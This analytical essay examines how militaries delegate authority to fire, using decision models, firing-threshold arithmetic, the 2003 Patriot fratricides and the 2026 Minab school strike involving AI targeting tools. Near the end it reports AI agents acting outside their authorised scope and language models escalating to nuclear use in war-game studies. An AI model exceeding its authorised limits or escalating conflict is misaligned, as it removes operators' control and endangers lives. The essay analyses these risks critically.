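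The requirement for visual identification is a valuable safeguard. The crew of the *Vincennes* and the Iranian missile operator who fired at flight 752 had never seen the aircraft they shot at. A fighter pilot alongside an airliner in daylight would be very unlikely to mistake it for a drone. Identification is harder at night, which is when the Italian pilots shot down their drone. A pilot may also fire despite a clear view. The Soviet pilot who shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, later said that he had seen its rows of windows and known that it was a civilian type.

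Recent flights in the region show some of the traffic Uedem has to tell apart. *NATO reagavo skubiai* ("NATO reacted urgently"), tv3.lt's summary of one week's flights, reports that on Tuesday 15 September, the day of the shoot-down over Kaišiadorys, NATO jets also took off to intercept unidentified objects that turned out to be a flock of birds. Three days later the jets met three Russian aircraft flying to Kaliningrad with their transponders off and no flight plans. Two were fighters and the third was a Tu-134, a Soviet aircraft designed as an airliner. They stayed in international airspace, but if one had strayed over Lithuania, the radar at Uedem could not have shown how many passengers it was carrying.

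Großwald argues that responsibility for a mistake over Vilnius would now fall on NATO's military command, rather than on a national government as before. That may be formally true, but people in Vilnius would still ask their own government why it had agreed to the rules, and the pilot's government would also have to answer for the shot. If either government then imposed a new caveat, a single mistake could undo much of what the allies agreed in Ankara.

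## What a delegation must specify, and when it is worth the risk

The public accounts of the Ankara decision do not specify what a pilot may do after losing radio contact with Uedem. A delegation order has to settle such points in advance. The table contains a sample order, with invented numbers, for the major who commands the battery at the port. Beside each term is a case in which that term was missing or badly defined.

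| Term | The major's order | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The officer commanding the battery, who may not pass the authority on | Around 1960 the US Pacific commander passed his nuclear authority to subordinates |
| Trigger | An attack on the harbour by a low-flying aircraft or missile | On 11 September 2001 Arnold's message let pilots fire merely because an aircraft did not respond |
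| Evidence required | The object is within 20 km, below 100 metres, heading for the quays and silent on the emergency frequency, and a camera confirms its type | A 1958 draft let US commanders assume that unidentified attackers were Soviet or Chinese |
| Permitted act | Two interceptors for each object | The Soviet directive of 21 June 1941 sent troops to their posts but left unclear when they could shoot |
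| Limits of place and target | Over the sea only, and never inside the civil air route | Until October 1968, US orders for a dead or missing president included a strike on China, whoever had attacked |
| Duty to report | By telephone to the general, within a minute of firing | Short's report before Pearl Harbor left out reconnaissance, and nobody in Washington noticed |
| Expiry | 72 hours after the general activates the order | Eisenhower's nuclear instructions ran on under Kennedy, who renewed them only tacitly |
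| Recall | A code word from the general, which the major repeats back | Iranian attacks on Gulf states continued after the interim council ordered a halt in March 2026 |

The trigger, which is the event that justifies firing, is easy to confuse with the evidence the major must see before she may treat that event as real. An order that gives only the trigger leaves her to decide how sure she has to be.

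Denmark has an order that specifies little more than a trigger. After President Donald Trump threatened to seize Greenland, the defence ministry confirmed that the directive, which dates from 1952, was still in force (Brezar, 2026, *Danish soldiers would shoot back if invaded, government confirms*). Forces that come under attack must start fighting at once. According to the wording printed by the British broadcaster LBC, they may not wait for orders or ask for them, whether or not their commanders know that a war has begun. The directive was a response to April 1940, when communications partly collapsed and many Danish units did not know what to do.

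The Danish directive gives the authority to anyone under attack and sets no end date. In Greenland, the Arctic Command would assess whether an event was an attack, but this helps only units that can reach it. A sergeant who had lost contact would have to judge for himself whether allied soldiers landing at his airfield were invading. The officials who drafted the directive in 1952 were presumably not thinking of American troops. A country that once lost its independence in a morning may reasonably accept that risk, but the same wording would be reckless for a missile battery beside a busy airport.

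Rules of engagement are usually narrower. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) gives drafters a menu of rules with blanks for details such as whom a force may protect. Under its method, a commander may do only what the rules authorise, apart from self-defence. Subordinates may narrow the rules but not widen them.

The handbook also describes retained rules, which cannot be used until a specified commander approves. The commander can approve each use separately or release the rule for a set period, area or mission. Case-by-case approval would take up the time that delegating to the major was meant to save. Release for a period would avoid that delay, so the general could keep her rule inactive in quiet months and activate it for 72 hours when strategic warning arrives.

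### What the commander knows and what she wants

However well the general drafts the order, he gains from delegating only if the major's better knowledge outweighs any difference between her aims and his. Dessein (2000), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, built an economic model of this trade-off. The simplest version uses three numbers, and the values here are illustrative.

Suppose the best distance at which to open fire depends on the haze, the shipping and the speed of the object, which only the major can observe. The general knows that the best distance averages 20 km and that its variance, σ², is 9, so on a typical day it is about 3 km from the average. The major knows the best distance but prefers to fire b = 2 km further out, because she will be under the missile if she misses. The government's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen distance and the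 best one.

If the general delegates, the major is off by 2 km every time, which gives a loss of b² = 4. If the general instead fixes the distance at 20 km without knowing the conditions, the expected loss is σ² = 9. Delegating is the better of these two options because b² < σ². The general could also wait for an accurate report and then choose the distance himself. Waiting removes both errors but adds a loss of c from the delay, so it is best when c is below both b² and σ². He should therefore wait if c = 3 and delegate if c = 6.

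Even when reports are slow, delegating to the major is not always the best choice. If she preferred to fire 4 km further out, the loss from delegation would be 16. The general would then do better to impose the fixed distance whenever the loss from a report exceeded 9.

The Joint Chiefs reasoned similarly in their order to Strategic Air Command, which the Office of the Historian published. They assumed that after a nuclear attack the president would know roughly as much as the Defense Department about the attack's size and who had launched it. While the telephones worked, a commander's superior knowledge was worth almost nothing, so the president kept the decision to retaliate. The commander could act only once communication was impossible, when c was effectively infinite.

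In the full model the general can ask the major for a report, but if she wants to fire further out, she will describe the conditions as worse than they are. The general expects this and discounts what she tells him, so some of her knowledge goes unused. According to *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, Dessein concluded that delegation is better than this kind of reporting whenever the reports could convey anything useful. The same paper finds that reporting can be better when a senior official with the opposite leaning sits between the two and filters the reports. A cautious colonel between an eager major and the general might therefore be worth the delay, if there is time.

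Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that keeping a veto over delegated decisions as a safeguard usually leaves the superior worse off, unless the two sides' aims are very far apart. A subordinate who expects a veto proposes whatever will get past it rather than what the facts call for. The finding counts against national caveats that require a call to the capital for every drone. It counts much less against a presidential veto over nuclear weapons, where even a small difference in aims could lead to millions of deaths.

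Choosing whether to fire also differs from choosing a distance because there are only two options. *Accept or Reject* models such decisions and finds that when the superior has no information of his own, asking for advice leads to the same result as delegating. The subordinate recommends firing in strong cases and some weak ones, and the superior agrees because the recommendations are sound on average. The superior in Bahrain who approved the *Vincennes*'s shot was in nearly this position.

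With a second battery at the port, both might fire at the same missile and let another through. That risk may not justify letting the general decide for both. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008), which models a company with several divisions, finds that local decisions can be better even when coordination is extremely important. In the model, a greater need to coordinate improves communication between the division managers and worsens their communication with headquarters. A direct line between the two majors might therefore help more than a faster line to the general.

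### The firing threshold

Once the major has the authority, she needs to know how sure to be before she uses it. Let p be the probability that the object is attacking, L the cost of not firing at a real attacker and M the cost of a false engagement. If she fires, the expected cost is (1 − p)M. If she holds fire, it is pL. Firing is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)M, which rearranges to

p > M/(L + M).

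The deaths on Iran Air flight 655 and on the USS *Stark* give illustrative values of M = 290 and L = 37. The threshold is then 290/327, so a captain who faces these stakes and wants to minimise deaths should fire only if he is at least about 89% sure.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. For an uncrewed drone whose debris might kill one person, M = 1 and the threshold falls to about 0.03. The threshold is higher for weapons that sometimes miss. If an interceptor stops only 70% of attackers, firing saves 0.7L on average, and the threshold for the airliner case rises to 0.92.

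The difference in aims from Dessein's model also matters here. A captain who counts each of his own crew twice would use L = 74 and fire at a probability of 0.80. He might sincerely say that he was following the government's rule. A government can limit this by setting M and L itself and writing the threshold into the order, so that the captain estimates only the probability.

### Rare attacks and imperfect indicators

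People tend to overestimate that probability when attacks are rare. In this illustration, 1 radar contact in 200 is hostile, and each warning indicator is right 95% of the time for both hostile and harmless contacts. The indicators are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The table covers 200,000 contacts.

| Contacts that set off | Hostile | Harmless | Share that are hostile |
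|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator yet checked | 1,000 | 199,000 | 0.5% |
| One indicator | 950 | 9,950 | 9% |
| Two indicators | 903 | 498 | 64% |
| Three indicators | 857 | 25 | 97% |

After one alarm from a 95% accurate indicator, the contact is still probably harmless, because 5% of the many airliners and fishing planes is far more than 95% of the few attackers. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 19 to 199 after one alarm, 361 to 199 after two, and 6,859 to 199 after three.

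With a threshold of 0.89, the major should wait for the third alarm. Waiting lets through the 143 of the 1,000 attackers that never set off all three indicators. For the drone with a threshold of 0.03, one alarm is enough.

The initial probability that a contact is hostile matters as much as the indicators. On a night when 1 contact in 10 is hostile, one alarm raises that probability to 68% and a second raises it to 98%, so the major could fire after the second. The main argument for an expiry date is that an order written for such a night becomes dangerous if it remains in force when far fewer contacts are hostile. Expecting an attack can also lead people to overestimate the initial probability. On the morning Iran shot down flight 752, its forces were expecting an attack, but most of the aircraft leaving Tehran's airport were still airliners.

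Real indicators are rarely independent, because one fact often sets off several. Cole and colleagues list possible signs of hostile intent, including closing to within weapon range, adopting an attack profile and ignoring warnings, but caution that no checklist is conclusive. A harmless airliner whose route passes over a warship shows two of these signs if the ship sends warnings on a frequency the airliner cannot receive, because it comes within range and appears to ignore them. People also copy each other's errors, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did after one operator reported a military code.

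If half of the harmless contacts that set off one indicator also set off the next, the probability that a contact is hostile is 15% after two alarms, not 64%, and 26% after three, not 97%. A crew that treats these alarms as independent will think it is well past the threshold when the contact is probably an airliner.

A better third indicator would fail for different reasons from the other two. The handbook suggests that a ship change its own course and speed to see whether the contact keeps following it. An airliner will hold its route whether or not its radio and transponder are working. The manoeuvre takes time, and a shore battery can't do it, which is why the major's order requires a camera. The camera would be useless in fog, so the order should specify whether she may then fire without it.

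### Opponents who learn the trigger

The 95% figure assumes that attackers still behave as they did when someone measured the indicator. An opponent who learns the major's conditions can fly at 110 metres or answer on the emergency frequency with an airline's call sign. If she must see every indicator before firing, the attacker has to defeat only one. A rule that requires any two of the three is harder to evade, but a contact that meets it has only a 41% chance of being hostile, even if the indicators are independent. Israel's assumption in 1973 that Egypt would wait for long-range aircraft also relied on the attacker not changing its behaviour.

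Sometimes the opponent wants the major to fire. Her order allows two interceptors for each object, so ten cheap drones could use up twenty interceptors before the real missiles arrive. The opponent could also fly a fighter close to an airliner, hoping that she hits the airliner by mistake and that the civilian deaths can be publicized.

Keeping the rules secret offers some protection. Cole and colleagues note that rules for actual operations are generally classified, and they advise commanders to keep reviewing them as the enemy's tactics change. But an opponent can learn a lot about the rules by sending drones a little closer each week and recording when the battery switches on its radar. The general can vary the conditions, though a tired crew may then apply last week's version. Secrecy also weakens deterrence and makes the order harder for allies to approve.

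Denmark can publish its directive with little risk because the trigger is an attack on its territory. An opponent can't easily exploit that trigger without attacking, although a staged incident might draw an isolated unit into firing first. The same is broadly true of Norway's 1949 resolution. Conditions such as height, speed and radio silence need more protection because harmless aircraft can meet them and hostile ones can avoid them.

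### Costs outside the formulas

The threshold counts only the people in the target and those it might kill, but expected deaths from escalation can outweigh both. Suppose a fighter with one pilot approaches a ship, so that M = 1 and L = 37, and shooting at it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that kills 100,000 people. Firing then adds an expected E = 100 deaths, whether or not the fighter was attacking. The threshold becomes (M + E)/(L + M), or 101/38, which is greater than 1, so the captain should never fire. Without E, he should fire once the probability of an attack reaches about 3%.

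This result depends entirely on E, which nobody can measure. Letting an attack succeed may also lead to war, and perhaps is more likely to do so than stopping it, in which case the correction should lower the threshold. A captain with three minutes to decide can't easily judge whether E is positive or negative, let alone how large it is. His government should make that judgment beforehand and use it to limit which targets he may fire on, for example only drones.

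The models also treat the gap between the commander's aims and the government's as fixed, when it partly depends on what happened to the last officer who made a mistake. *Rulers and Generals*, a formal model of command in autocracies, finds that generals whom the ruler rates above any likely replacement avoid decisive battles, even ones they should fight, while those rated below the replacements gamble regardless of their own judgment of the odds. Democracies also signal how they will treat officers who make mistakes, as the United States did with the captains of the *Stark* and the *Vincennes*. An order could reduce this pressure by promising that an officer who keeps to its terms will not suffer for an honest error, whether in acting or in holding back.

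Some things at stake can't sensibly be measured in lives. A sailor and an airline passenger count the same in the threshold, although the sailor carries weapons and the law of armed conflict forbids attacks directed at civilians. Eriksen killed at least 600 people when he sank the *Blücher* at Oscarsborg, and Norway's king and government stayed free as a result. Denmark has kept the 1952 directive, although a garrison in Greenland that obeyed it against an American landing would probably lose, and soldiers would die without changing who held the island.

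## Delegation when machines set the pace

The major at the port has little time because the missile is fast. American planners were also short of time before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Nobody had fired at them, but they had to prepare a very large opening assault quickly. They relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 streams of data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI tools turned work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". His forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

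### Which steps get shorter

AI can speed up every step of the response chain to some extent, but each step has a part that software cannot shorten.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Searching sensor data for faint tracks | Objects that no sensor picks up |
| Identification | Matching a track or image with known types | Working out what a crew intends |
| Report | Summarising data and sending it on | Jammed or broken links |
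| Decision | Ranking targets, proposing weapons | Agreement among ministers or allies |
| Order | Passing coordinates to the weapon | Confirming that the order is genuine |
| Action | Planning a route | The weapon's flight |

The largest gains in speed so far have come in preparing decisions. According to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, drawing up a list of proposed targets could take staff hours in earlier wars, but before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes.

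Faster decisions do not help if nobody detects the attack. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports the Army investigators' finding that American and partner forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks but did not detect this drone. Survivors complained that the buildings were poorly fortified, and thicker walls might have helped them even though the drone went undetected.

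Flight time limits how much time faster decisions can save. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880 km/h, so it needs half an hour to reach a target 440 km away. If staff cut the time for approving that target from an hour to a minute, the total time falls from 90 minutes to 31. Cutting approval from a minute to a second saves less than another minute. Staff can also redirect newer Tomahawks in flight, so they could in principle keep checking the target after launch. Quicker tracking of the missile that approached Türkiye in March would have given NATO a little more time to decide, but the interceptor would still have needed minutes to reach it.

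Software helps even less with political agreement. It can give 32 ambassadors the same summary at the same moment, but France, Germany and Belgium held up Türkiye's request in 2003 for reasons other than a lack of information.

Checking whether old information is still true falls somewhere in between. A computer can compare two satellite images in seconds, but someone has to obtain a recent image, and the result has to reach the planners' database, which it never did at Minab, a city in southern Iran.

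### Advice, preset limits and scripts

People use "AI in command" for arrangements that differ widely in where a human makes the decision. In one, software labels an object hostile and recommends firing, but a major still holds the authority to decide. The main danger there is that she starts approving whatever the software recommends without judging for herself.

If she switches the battery to automatic, she decides in advance when it will fire. The danger is that it will fire on an object that meets the preset conditions for a reason nobody foresaw, such as an airliner with a failed transponder making an emergency descent.

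A general's staff has plenty of time to think when scripting an operation, but the target may change after they finish. More computing power on the day of the operation does not fix this unless somebody uses it to check the target again.

In the campaign against Iran, staff used software to sort and rank targets, many of which analysts had listed long before. Cooper said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

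### Automatic air defence and the Patriot in 2003

Engineers built automatic weapon modes decades ago for attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. The gun that stood idle on the *Stark* had such a mode. The Patriot, a longer-range American air-defence system, has one too. Its computer compares the speed, height and course of each track with preset criteria and labels it as an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at any track that meets the criteria unless the crew stop it. The crew depend on the computer's label in both modes.

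Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The computer had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an electronic query to identify it, got no reply and fired.

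The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The inquiry found that the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered such weapons in general and not just the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

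The next day a radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at it. The missile wrecked the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but hurt nobody.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A false track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", without intending it to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the computer fired the missiles as soon as the launchers were ready.

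In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The system had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Over the same weeks, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. The board calculated that the units had millions of chances to detect a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. This is an example of the base-rate problem. The board also criticised the poor performance of identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. It noted that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and recommended more operator control in other conditions.

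Keeping an operator beside the machine helps only if he is paying attention. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the incidents, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at supervising a system when they rarely have to intervene. Their attention drifts during hours of routine, and then they have seconds to understand what the computer is doing. He wanted crews to train much more on recognising when the computer's labels were wrong.

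The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Developers must also test the weapons in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, which addresses the risk that an enemy will learn the conditions attached to delegated authority.

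Limiting the local-defence exemption to equipment targets would have done little to protect the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot's computer had classified their aircraft as a missile.

A Patriot computer does only what its criteria allow. Newer AI agents plan their own steps towards a goal, and in 2026 AI developers reported several cases in which agents had acted outside the scope their operators had authorised. Delegated authority comes with limits of place, target and time, which work only if the holder keeps to them. The threat of court-martial can deter an officer from ignoring those limits, but it does not restrain software. For an AI agent, the limits would have to be built into separate equipment that the agent cannot alter, such as a launcher that will not fire outside a fixed area.

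### Fordow and Minab

Burak Oktenli's commentary for RUSI presents Operation Midnight Hammer, the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, as a model of command. Seven B-2 bombers flew to Iran while a second group flew towards Guam as a decoy. Over about 25 minutes the seven dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at Isfahan. Engineers had designed the bomb for deeply buried targets and tested it repeatedly, and planners had worked out how many each site needed. The lead pilot over Fordow did not have to decide whether to attack it, which weapon to use or how many to drop.

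Oktenli contrasts this with Operation Epic Fury, the campaign that began the following February. On its first day, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an account of Bloomberg's investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval compound. In Oktenli's view, compressing targeting to seconds removed the time when someone would have checked whether the information was current.

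He answers two objections. The first is that Midnight Hammer was easier because it involved a few fixed sites that analysts had watched for years. He concedes that this explains part of the difference, but replies that the school was not hard to find either. He argues that the failure was that no step in the process required anyone to ask whether nine-year-old data was still accurate. The second objection is that armies cannot script most combat. He accepts this and narrows his claim to say that, at any speed, there should be a point where someone exercises the authority to strike and validates the data, and that others should be able to inspect that point.

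Later reporting supports Oktenli's recommendation better than his account of what went wrong. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the compound would have been a "deliberate target" on a list that the United States had built up over decades. Reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If the officials are right, people had made the essential decision in advance and without time pressure, as Oktenli recommends, but it had since gone out of date. The same thing happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners had used old maps to locate a different building.

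Sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets for the start of the war (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. On this evidence, a checkpoint like the one Oktenli wants seems to have existed, and officers had the authority to bypass it. A stricter system would drop an expired target from the list until a named officer had signed for it, much as the major's authority lapses after 72 hours.

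Other checks also failed. Commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances around the school by about 2017, and a football field a year later. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guards facility. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to The Free Press Journal, and no specialist of this kind reviewed the site, nor did the rules require it.

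The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds in September to call the school strike a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site without verifying it properly, and had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The US government rejected the mission's findings. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by mid-October, and officials planned to withhold them until after the November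 elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Midnight Hammer was precise and well executed, but Cohen recalls that a later Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found that the strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to President Trump's claim. Careful planning made it likely that the bombs would hit the right places, but could not guarantee what they would achieve there.

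### Whether AI contributed to the error

The first official accounts mostly cleared AI of blame. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. A New York Times report, reprinted by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, said investigators had examined AI models and other data tools, and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti went further, arguing that software might have prevented the strike, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings and comparing old and new images would have shown the walls.

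Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, some staff at Central Command had put too much trust in Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It nevertheless added functions afterwards that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

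These accounts are compatible. Nobody has shown that software chose the school on its own, and the false label was years older than the war. But if staff thought the machine was checking the data, they had a reason not to check it themselves. The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas the New York Times report says it helped identify points of interest and did not directly create targets.

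AI also made the pace possible, and the pace left less time for review. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. The United States was choosing when to start the war, so it could have found those hours and had little need to cut review short. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from rushing to answer an attack.

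Striking targets faster also leaves less time to catch mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose five of the 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings. An air force that works through the list in ten days may discover the first mistake in time to recheck the remaining targets. If it works through the list in one day, it will probably have hit all five before anyone has studied the damage.

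### An ally's right to refuse

In coalition operations, a national commander can usually play a "red card", refusing to let their country's forces take part in a strike that breaks that country's rules. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, France objected to several proposed targets, including bridges in Belgrade. Oktenli points out that a red card depends on an officer having time to review the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. If the targeting process takes seconds, he argues, commanders still formally hold the right but have no time to use it. He finds no solution to this problem in NATO's current standards.

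The threat is most serious for targets that appear during the battle, such as a missile launcher that has just left a tunnel. An ally could review a building on a target list days ahead, if the country running the campaign shares the list and does not change it at the last minute. An ally could have reviewed the Minab target this way.

For moving targets, an ally could set its refusals in advance. Its government might instruct the software never to assign its aircraft a target within 200 metres of a hospital, or any target in a certain city. This turns the red card into a national caveat, which the software can apply at any speed but only to what the database contains. A ban on attacking schools would not have protected the school at Minab, because the database listed it as a naval facility. A ban on attacking any building without an image from the past year would have kept the ally's aircraft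 from taking part in the strike.

Even a working red card lets a country withhold only its own forces. Oktenli asks whose standard was used to confirm the data, a question that matters most to an ally that supplies intelligence but no aircraft. Its satellite image might help select a target for a strike it would have refused to carry out.

### How readily people accept automated advice

The misplaced trust that Bloomberg's sources described is well known from experiments. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to certain readings. Half had a computer aid that usually alerted them correctly. When the aid failed to give an alert, the students who had it noticed 59% of the readings that needed a response, compared with 97% for students without it, although both groups could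 see the same accurate gauges. Central Command's staff may have made the same mistake, taking the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent test of whether people give up a correct judgment when a machine disagrees. The 558 participants took part in simulated drone strikes, after seeing pictures of civilian victims so that they would take the task seriously. Aerial pictures flashed past with symbols marking enemies or civilians, and the participants had to remember which was which. They made a choice, heard a robot's opinion, and could then change their minds before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but the participants reversed their choice in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

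Experience changes how people treat advice from AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new targeting program may therefore leave officers at the stage where they are most likely to rely on it too much.

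These experiments don't measure how a trained crew would behave. Students lose nothing if a simulated aircraft crashes, and remembering flashed pictures is harder than reading a good radar display. But the inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, so training can strengthen that trust as well as weaken it.

### Language models in simulated crises

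Other researchers have let language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five models to run eight imaginary countries. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons.

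Those models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, and the most any did under pressure was reduce the level of violence. New Scientist reported that the models played 21 games and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran the games, found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. If real systems behaved this way, they would become more dangerous under time pressure, which is the condition that leads governments to use them.

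Comparing language models with people gives a more moderate picture. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then ran the same game with language models. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. The comparison matters because a high rate of nuclear use in a game may partly result from the game's design, since designers want a crisis and usually include nuclear weapons among the players' options.

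The models are also sensitive to wording. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models answer in their own words in military crisis simulations, and found that rephrasing a question without changing its meaning could substantially change their recommendations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing to proliferation and arms control, and cites earlier work showing that models are unreliable on multiple-choice questions.

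These experiments cannot show how likely a real system would be to start a war. No government has announced that it would let a language model choose between attack and withdrawal. A deployed system would probably have different instructions, and officers could probably reject its advice. The simulations do show that a model can reason fluently about deterrence and still never back down. An officer who reads only its latest recommendation could easily mistake that tendency for a judgment about the current crisis.

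### Up or down the chain of command

A common argument is that AI will push authority down to the person or machine closest to the attack, because a distant general will have no time to take part and an opponent may jam his communications.

Others expect senior commanders to delegate less, because better data tempts them to make decisions themselves. P. W. Singer described this in *Tactical Generals* (2009), before the current wave of AI. A four-star general proudly told him that he had watched live drone video for two hours, ordered a strike on a compound and personally chosen the size of the bomb. Software that combines data from every sensor in a theatre would let such a general monitor much more of the fighting.

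Dessein's model shows why both arguments can be right. The general's loss from not knowing the best firing distance was σ² = 9, and his loss from the major's preference for firing early was b² = 4, so he did better to delegate. If combined sensor data cuts the loss from uncertainty to 3, he should keep the decision. If the enemy then jams the link, that loss returns to 9 and he needs the major to decide again. By then, if the army has grown used to central control, the major may never have made the decision before.

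The war of 2026 showed both patterns. Iran's Guards had prepared to fight without Tehran because they expected to lose contact with it. The United States had little reason to fear losing its own links, and senior commanders approved the strikes. But approving 1,000 targets in a day is very different from studying one compound for two hours. Even without sleep or meals, a commander who personally approved each target would have 86 seconds for it. He would mostly be confirming what software and junior staff had put in front of him, so the real choice can shift to them even as formal authority moves up to senior commanders.

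*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) argues that AI makes people more important in war, because when machines make prediction easier, good data and judgment about what to do with a prediction become more valuable. The Minab case fits this argument well. A planner could get a ranked target in minutes but needed somebody who knew that the building had become a school.

### Giving leaders more time

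The port's owners could also reduce the pressure to decide quickly by building shelters, spreading the fuel tanks out and keeping spare cranes. These measures reduce L, the harm from not firing at a real attacker. In the example of the airliner and the ship, cutting L from 37 to 10 raises the threshold for firing from 89% to 97%, so the major can let a doubtful object come closer. She still has to stop most real missiles, so these measures do not remove the need for delegation, but they reduce the benefit of a hasty shot.

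The case for giving leaders more time to decide is strongest for nuclear weapons. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. After detection and assessment, an American president who wanted to launch before it landed might have less than ten minutes to decide. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, has argued for many years that governments should lengthen this time, for instance by removing weapons from plans that require a prompt launch. If AI shortened the assessment by two minutes, a government could give the president those minutes to decide, or it could plan to launch sooner, which would leave no extra time to think.

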